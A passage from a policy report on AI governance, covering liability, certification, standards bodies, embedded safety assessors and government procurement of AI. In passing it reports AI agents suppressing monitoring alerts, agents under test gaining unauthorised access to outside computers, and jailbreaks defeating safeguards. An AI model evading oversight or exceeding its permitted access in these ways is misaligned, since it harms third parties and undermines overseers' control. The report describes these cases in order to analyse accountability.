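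A published report also puts other companies on notice. When the American and British institutes reported that jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they noted the same weakness in other models. The developers of those models would struggle to claim ignorance of it. Over time, a widely used test can become part of what courts expect from a careful developer, even if no statute requires it.

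A good result can help the defence in the same way, but only on what was tested. Institutes often have limited time with a model before release, and a developer may change it afterwards. Passing a test of biological risks would not be evidence of how the model responds to a suicidal teenager. A court would also need someone to explain the methods, since judges often lack the expertise to evaluate complex AI systems, as the RAND panel pointed out. An institute's scientists could help, as long as giving evidence did not take up too much of their time.

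There is some reason to think this would make developers less willing to cooperate. Bonta's complaint cites safety research that OpenAI itself published, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. The eight other states cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. That is one side's account, and companies resist subpoenas for many reasons. But a lawyer who has read these complaints might well advise a client to ask an institute for an oral briefing instead of a written report.

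Liability's effect on a developer's willingness to be tested depends on the rule. Under negligence, a warning that the developer ignored is damaging evidence, and in many American states it can also expose the company to punitive damages. Staying ignorant is only a partial defence, because a court can ask what the company should have known. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm whether or not it knew of the fault, so it has much less to lose by letting an institute test its system, and it gains the chance to fix any fault found. Strict liability might therefore produce more cooperation than negligence does.

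A narrower solution is to change the rules of evidence. American federal courts already bar claimants from using repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier carelessness, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. Congress could extend similar protection to an institute's report if the developer fixes the weakness the institute found before release. The protection should end if the developer ignores the finding, because a victim would then need the report most.

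### Immunity in exchange for certification

Some proposals go further and protect developers from lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would receive a safe harbour from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when customers misuse their models.

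Ball doubts that a single public regulator could keep up with AI. He would have several certifiers compete and try different methods, under government oversight meant to stop them from lowering their standards. His list of desirable safeguards includes giving models to the government for testing before release, so a certifier could make an institute's evaluation a condition of certification.

The worked example shows a difficulty with this exchange. Without the safeguard, the company with $2 billion expects to pay $20 million a year in damages, so immunity is worth $20 million a year to it. If the certifier requires the $50 million safeguard, the company will not seek certification. A developer that can pay the full $10 billion would seek it, but the threat of damages already gives that developer enough reason to buy the safeguard, so immunity would remove its victims' claims without making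 them any safer.

Immunity works better when lawsuits are unreliable. Suppose the rich developer expects victims to win 60% of the time. The safeguard would then save it $48 million in damages, slightly less than the safeguard costs. A certificate that grants immunity would save it $60 million, which is enough to justify buying the safeguard. Legal costs and fear of an unpredictable jury would make certification attractive in more cases. Certification could also secure precautions that a court would never consider.

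A certifier whose income depends on developers has a reason to be lenient, since developers can take their business elsewhere. The government would need a way to detect this, such as having an institute retest a sample of certified models. A legislature could also limit the immunity it offers. It might treat a certificate only as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut by showing that the company had hidden a known danger. Or it might grant immunity only to companies with enough insurance to compensate victims anyway.

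Ball's proposal would leave much of the present litigation unaffected. It does not protect companies from consumer protection law, which several of the attorneys general rely on. It might not cover a teenager's suicide, where the dispute is as much about the chatbot's design as the user's conduct. No customer misused anything in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would have had to defend that case even with a certificate.

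## How do standards and audits turn test methods into obligations?

The private certifiers in Ball's proposal would need a written test to check developers against, and so will the auditors that Illinois requires from 2028. An institute can design the test, but it becomes an obligation only after a standards body adopts it and a law or contract requires it.

### From a laboratory method to a legal duty

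In February 2025 the British institute published principles for evaluating a model's safeguards against misuse, including how easily jailbreaks defeat them, with a template for developers to fill in. At this stage the method is advisory, and developers are not required to use it.

A standards body would have to turn a test method into a specification that two testers could follow and reach the same result. Among other things, it would have to decide how many attacks to run and who designs them, because these choices determine how safe a model must be to pass. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1 in 100 such attacks would succeed. A model that received a million of them might still give nearly 10,000 harmful answers. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the tester needs to run about 3,000 attacks and have them all fail. The choice of who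 designs the attacks matters because real attackers do not choose theirs at random.

A legislature can then refer to the standard in law. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards. A Texas law in force since January 2026 goes further by giving a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it otherwise substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. The EU goes further still by presuming that systems that meet its harmonised standards comply with the legal requirements those standards cover.

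An auditor compares what the company did with what the standard requires. The auditor can report that a model passed the test, but someone else is usually responsible for checking whether the test itself is good.

### What the main documents do

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks ("govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), tests and tracks the risks ("measure"), and acts on the most important ones ("manage"). The framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone for using it.

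Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private bodies whose members represent national standards organisations, published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work.

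| Document | What it covers | Who checks | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | None by itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | A certification body | None by itself |
| EU harmonised standard | Requirements of the AI Act | The provider or an outside body | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal |

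An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company runs the required processes, not that a given model is safe. The auditors interview staff and sample records, but they do not attack the model or measure what it can do. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer might well satisfy the standard if it decided to tolerate jailbreaks succeeding half the time, recorded its reasons and reviewed the decision every year. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, while a frontier developer may release several models in one year.

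Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025. In the summer of 2026, agents it was testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which never covered how an agent would behave in a badly isolated test. Good records can still help investigators find out who approved the test and on what grounds.

### How Europe's standards fell behind its law

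In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by the end of April 2025. These systems are used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, or as safety components in products such as lifts. The AI Act did not become law until the summer of 2024, so for the first year the drafters worked towards a text that legislators were still changing.

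According to the European Commission's revised request, the presumption of conformity extends to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, as far as the standards cover them. Those articles deal with risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Without a standard, the company has to decide what that means and defend its answer if an authority disagrees. If a standard specifies a method, the company can follow it, and the authority then has to show that the company misapplied the method or that the system breaks the law anyway.

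The presumption matters more because most providers of high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception among the uses the Act lists, but even their providers can choose to assess themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards. If those standards don't exist, they need an outside assessor. A weak standard could therefore both lower the requirements and remove the independent check.

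CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. That October they adopted a faster procedure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "an exceptional and temporary measure". A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. Under the measure, a draft that does well at the enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but companies may have to apply a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

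The first result was EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard's requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, Europe's first harmonised AI standard therefore covers a company's procedures. A provider that follows it still needs another way to show that its product is accurate or secure.

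The standards on those subjects were still drafts in May 2026, three months before the first high-risk duties were due to start. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry that month, as did its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, about eight months behind schedule, and its logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, more than 15 months behind. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development. The published count overstates progress because it includes documents such as a report on environmental sustainability and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

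### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, took its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

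The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's duties for listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so job applicants and borrowers will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. It also moved the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the delays to the "delayed preparation of standards" and to national authorities that were late in setting up their side of the system.

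The new date could also leave companies little time. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard against the Act before citing it, which took about three months for EN 18286. At that pace, the logging standard would be cited around the start of September 2027, three months before companies have to comply.

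The Act did not make the duties legally conditional on the standards. Companies could have complied by other means, at a higher cost and with less certainty. But once legislators had promised a simpler way to comply, they found it hard to enforce the duties without it, and private committees that Parliament could not command came to control the timetable.

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to its confirmation that standards were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start, but legislators preferred fixed dates. A floating date would have spared companies from having to comply without a standard. It would also have given them a reason to work slowly on the standards, because many of the experts who write them work for companies that will have to follow them. The European Ombudsman has examined a complaint about the transparency of the standard-writing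 process and the range of experts on the committee.

The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate, and legislators could have told it to prepare them as a backup. The EU could also have asked independent experts to turn the legal text into detailed steps, as they did in under a year for the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Neither approach would have produced the broad agreement that CEN and CENELEC look for. Still, a government writing a similar law would benefit from having an interim test ready when the duties start, and a national AI safety institute is an obvious body to write it.

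### Three routes for an institute's methods

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three ways for institutes to feed their work into standards, assessing each for speed, legitimacy and participants' expertise.

An institute can work multilaterally through the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024. Each country sends one organisation, usually its national standards body, so the institute can only advise that body or lend it an expert. Countries outside the rich world are more likely to accept the resulting standards. But the process is slow, standards typically go five years between revisions, and readers generally have to buy them. The paper recommends this route for common vocabulary and for making systems work together.

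In a **plurilateral** approach, the institutes of like-minded governments could agree on methods among themselves and submit them to ISO later. The paper's candidates are the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit. This group has the expertise and could move quickly, even on safety thresholds, which depend on how much risk a society will accept. China might dismiss the result as the work of an exclusive club.

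The signatories are less like-minded than they were in 2024, now that the American institute's duties include opposing foreign regulation. They can probably still agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, but agreeing on a limit for it looks much harder.

The United States and China could hold **bilateral** negotiations, perhaps with other countries joining. They have the expertise, and a standard that both supported would probably spread. The paper suggests starting with plans for responding to incidents, which might build trust. But other countries and civil society would have little say, and American officials suspect China of using standards bodies for its own ends.

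China had no formal counterpart to an AI safety institute when the paper appeared. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has since helped lead the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for evaluations that countries can compare and review. Most of the 24 countries it assessed were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or verifying compliance. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss work that governments keep secret.

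### What the American and British institutes have contributed

Since 2025 the American institute has mainly produced drafts. It revised its guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models in January 2025, and a year later it published a draft on how to run automated benchmark tests. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST has also been trying out "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with public comment and then gives standards bodies as a starting point. This work depends on openness, but by the autumn of 2026 the institute had stopped publishing its research.

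The British institute has supplied methods and software, including the safeguard principles and its testing tool, Inspect, but Britain's quickest success in formal standards came from the science ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre. In January 2025 the ministry published a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that spring and a European standard by January 2026.

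That took about a year, partly because ETSI began with a finished text. But the standard sets basic security requirements and carries no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The only harmonised standard in force under the Act covers quality management, so no test that either institute designed has yet become part of European law.

### Audits without a standard

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certification body, which creates a conflict of interest. But a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can supervise the certifier by checking that it is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what certifiers of AI management systems must do.

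Nobody does that for the organisations that examine frontier models. They also lack an agreed standard to audit against, and some avoid the word "audit". METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

These organisations nevertheless gained much deeper access in the autumn of 2026. Leading developers pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive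 their developers; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
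| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study of monitoring planned | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
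| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, including at least one internal one | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The biggest difference is in how assessors may talk to staff. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo's assessors may speak freely only to employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

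Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An engineer who thinks a safety test is worthless will probably be slower to mention it as a result.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety employee, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had fired Korbak shortly before, so he is not a neutral witness. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that Transluce does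 not have employee-like access. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Who pays, and who may publish

METR took no payment for its first large study inside Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce also accepts no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing, equipment and desks. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it means that checking some of the world's richest companies depends on outside donations.

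The ties are not only financial. Apollo and METR had both worked with OpenAI before. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks Goodfire's present role looks much like contract work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself discloses those ties. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, which disclosure cannot fix.

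METR's first results give some evidence on both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a finding that an assessor captive to the company would have been unlikely to publish.

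In the main study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. For this study, the company could redact any non-public information, not just information in the set categories it announced in October.

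In late November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the full report or the missing information. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

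Anthropic may be right that publishing the evidence is dangerous, but someone could have checked it confidentially. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of the organisation being assessed. A law could require that such reports also go to a national AI safety institute, whose staff could then tell Parliament whether the unpublished evidence supports the published conclusion.

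### What happened when auditors stopped depending on the companies

*Governance at a Crossroads* (2025), a Harvard paper by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, proposes a public-private partnership to write AI standards and a market in which private firms carry out the audits. It presents this as a way to combine innovation with accountability. Much depends on who would choose the auditor, and the best evidence on this comes from factory audits.

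The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they missed almost nine in ten.

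For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants themselves cut their pollution. The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

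California's AB 1 would take the first of these steps for AI by having the state assign evaluators to large developers. The state could add the others by charging developers a fee, paying evaluators from a common fund and asking an institute to repeat a sample of their tests.

Gujarat's scheme would be hard to copy for frontier AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions in a day, but a specialist team needs weeks or months to assess a frontier model. Assigning auditors at random also does little to make them independent when only a handful of organisations can do the work and several have already worked for the company being audited. Finally, Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates, so a repeated reading could show that an auditor was wrong, whereas two evaluators who disagree about an AI model today may have used different tests.

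## Can government purchasing make AI safer?

A government that buys AI can require a safety test in the contract without waiting for a standards body or a legislature. The effect depends on whether the buyer asks for safety and how much the sale is worth to the supplier.

### From entry condition to termination

Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy an AI agent that reads benefit claims and drafts decisions. The ministry can start by accepting bids only from companies that publish a safety framework, hold a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, or have let an AI safety institute test the model.

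The contract can then require the supplier to log the agent's actions, report incidents within a set time and open its records to the ministry's auditors. Before paying, the ministry runs an acceptance test. It might give the agent 1,000 old claims with known answers, along with several hundred attempts to trick it into revealing personal data. If the agent fails the test or fails later, the ministry can refuse it, suspend it or end the contract.

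An acceptance test covers only the version tested, and suppliers replace models often. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, addressed this in a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Before replacing a model, the supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the agency gets at least 30 days to test a major new version and 15 days for a minor one.

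A national AI safety institute could write these tests, since few ministries employ anyone who can. It could also run them once and share the results among agencies. If a thorough assessment costs $500,000 and 40 agencies want the same model, assessing it separately would cost them $20 million, twice the American institute's annual budget. Each agency would still have to test its own use, because a model that is secure against hackers may misread benefit claims.

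The institute could also keep a list of assessed models for agencies to buy from. That would save the most effort, but it would turn a voluntary evaluation into a condition of sale. A developer that feared losing its place on the list might show the institute less, just as it might with a regulator. The list would also go out of date with every new version, and small suppliers could wait a long time to be added.

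### How much is a customer worth?

A supplier has little reason to spend more on meeting a customer's terms than it makes in profit from that customer. If a government spends $1 billion a year and the supplier's margin is 30%, the supplier has reason to spend up to $300 million of that on meeting the terms. If the government spends only $20 million, the limit is $6 million.

These figures are upper limits. The supplier will spend less if it doubts that the government would leave, perhaps because thousands of officials already depend on the product.

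Suppose the terms cost $10 million a year to meet. The large buyer will get them easily, but the small buyer will have to pay at least $4 million more, a price rise of 20%. If five small buyers ask for identical terms, $30 million of profit is at stake, so the supplier should agree. If each writes its own version and each version costs $10 million, the supplier can refuse all five. A small buyer may therefore do better to copy a larger buyer's clause than to write a stricter one. It can also ask for things that cost the supplier almost nothing, such as a test report already prepared for someone else.

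Joint purchasing can start within one government. According to Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight*, a March 2026 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to write contracts that make technology suppliers disclose usage and prices. The contracts must not limit sharing this information across agencies, so agencies can see their combined spending with a supplier.

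A government that uses its size to get a discount may have less leverage over safety. A 20% discount on the $1 billion contract would cut the supplier's profit from $300 million to $100 million, which is also the most it would then spend on meeting the terms. GSA has sought discounts through its OneGov programme. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies their products for $1, and *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a deal with discounts until September 2028. A company that charges $1 presumably hopes for larger sales later, so the government's leverage depends on those future purchases.

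Buying through a reseller also weakens the government's leverage, because the reseller may have no control over the model. Under the GSA clause, if another company decides to retire a model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the replacement.

### What the current rules require

| Rules | Who must follow them | Main demands | Dates in 2026 |
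|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 (April 2025) | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Tests and impact assessments for high-impact uses; contract terms on data and on changing supplier | Agencies had until April to meet the minimum practices for high-impact uses |
| US budget office memo M-26-04 (December 2025) | Same | Supplier documents; terms on truthfulness and political neutrality | Agencies had to update their policies by 11 March |
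| GSA clause | Suppliers of language models under contracts that contain it | Testing, records, notice of changes, suspension | In effect from 19 October |
| Australia's government AI policy and model clauses | Most federal agencies must follow the policy; the clauses are optional | Registers, accountable officials and impact assessments; supplier disclosure and records | Duties in the policy's second version phase in during the year |
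| EU model contractual clauses (March 2025) | Public buyers that choose to use them | Risk management, documentation, logs and audits | AI Act's high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments that automate decisions about people or businesses | Published impact assessment; rights to test and audit | Older systems had until 24 June to meet the 2025 amendments |

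The April 2025 memos replaced those of the Biden administration. The December memo mainly concerns political bias, because it carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". In that memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget director Vought (2025) tells agencies to ask suppliers for an acceptable-use policy, a technical summary such as a model card, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. An agency may also ask whether a company changed its model to comply with any non-federal government's rules, which would include California's and the EU's. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

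The memo does not ban any particular model, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out. It also gives the American institute no role in purchasing, but it leaves agencies free to develop general test methods, so the institute can continue that work.

GSA's clause is closer to a safety rule. The supplier must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's guardrails. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated tests of a model for safety, bias, truthfulness and "other factors", and may suspend its use at any time. An agency could include an institute's test among these tests. For AI agents, the supplier must provide a summary of any intermediate actions the system records. The law firm Wiley adds in *GSA Releases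 Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that suppliers must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

Even the US government had to bargain over these terms. The first draft met strong opposition, and a revised version in June gave suppliers notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected. The final clause caps the supplier's share of the cost of removing a system at 25% of the order's value, and several of its duties require only "reasonable" or "best" efforts. One term, on suspension, is stronger than in the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with the problem. GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking.

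Canada's directive has the firmest access requirements. A department that buys proprietary software must secure the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. The directive also sorts automated systems into four impact levels and requires more checks at the higher ones. It covers only administrative decisions, so it would apply to the benefits agent but not to a chatbot that helps officials write emails.

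The EU's clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A city that buys software to rank job applicants can use them to require risk management, logs and human oversight before the AI Act's postponed duties take effect. The clauses do not cover payment, acceptance or liability, so the city has to add its own acceptance test.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote model clauses for suppliers that use AI while providing a service and for suppliers that build an AI system for the government. Agencies can add the clauses to existing contract templates. Common wording is particularly useful to Australia because its government is a small customer for an American developer.

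### Do agencies follow their own rules?

Officials must act on purchasing rules before the rules bind suppliers, and they have often been slow to do so. According to its *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), the US Department of Energy issued its instructions on the December memo on 8 May 2026, about two months after the deadline. This is only one department, and its contracts may have included the required terms despite the delay.

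Older evidence from other countries is less favorable. Canada's directive has required impact assessments since 2020. By spring 2024, departments had published fewer than 20, while an academic register listed about 300 automated tools in federal use. Many of those tools made no decisions about people and needed no assessment, but the gap is wide. In Australia, the national auditor reported in 2025 that the tax office had not completed its own data-ethics assessments for about three-quarters of the AI models it was running.

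Agencies can also comply with purchasing rules without achieving much. Hickok (2026) criticises the American memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for demanding too little scrutiny of existing contracts. Under the memo, agencies need only amend those contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. An agency that receives a supplier's own bias scores complies even if nobody there can tell whether the scores are right. An institute could check a sample of them, much as engineers repeated auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat.

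### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used its position as a customer to try to remove a supplier's safety limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the department told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

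Anthropic argued that its own testing showed Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that officials also worried that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails or make the software stop working. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, though the company suggested this was a misunderstanding. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that elected officials, not corporations, should set the terms of war.

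On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk, or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the second treats the company as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

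These measures threatened Anthropic with losses far larger than the value of the contract. At $100 million a year and the 30% margin used above, Anthropic had reason to spend at most $30 million a year to keep the contract. The company told the court that the measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026, and the government did not rebut this.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down several agencies' orders to stop using Claude, the ban on contractors, and one of the two supply-chain labels. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

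On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other label by two votes to one. That label rests on a broader 2018 law. The majority read the law as covering any supplier that could manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and receiving a security label.

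On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely. Under the current rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but civilian agencies can still buy it.

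An institute could have helped with the disputed limit on autonomous weapons, because whether Claude is reliable enough for them is partly a technical question. An independent test would have given both sides better evidence than the supplier's word. Testing can't settle the other dispute, over the limit on surveillance, because it is about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. If purchasing terms can remove a supplier's limits, the public has to rely on legislation for whatever protection those limits gave.

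### Do other customers get a safer product?

In other fields, government purchasing has improved products for private buyers too. The economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Private developers in those cities then adopted the standard more often, partly because local builders and architects had learned how to meet it.

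The little evidence available for AI suggests that government purchasing leads to separate versions for government users. The California court order describes Claude Gov, which Anthropic made for national security users. It had fewer usage restrictions than the commercial product, and its monitoring could record risky prompts but not intervene. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude in 2025, it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access suited to the agency's work.

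A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or usage policy for one customer at modest cost, which is much harder with a physical product. This keeps a government's unusual demands, including demands for fewer safeguards, from affecting the version the public uses. But it also lets a ministry buy a model with strong safeguards while everyone else gets one with weaker safeguards.

Safety terms should spread more easily when they affect something all versions share, such as the underlying model's training or the developer's security, or when the government buys the ordinary commercial product. OMB is pushing agencies to buy commercial products, according to GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026). If a supplier reports under GSA's seven-day rule that a commercial model's guardrails have weakened, the warning is just as relevant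 to a hospital or bank that uses the same model, and GSA could publish it.

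## Do mandatory guardrails hold back a domestic AI industry?

Mandatory guardrails, unlike purchasing terms, apply to everyone in the market. Opponents say compliance has fixed costs, delays products, pushes investment abroad, and favours large firms, which can spread the costs over more sales. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that several scholars fear the AI Act could unintentionally slow innovation and the use of AI. Supporters reply that customers buy more readily from companies they trust, and that companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Both arguments influence governments. Australia set aside its planned guardrails in December 2025 and announced a regulator the following year.

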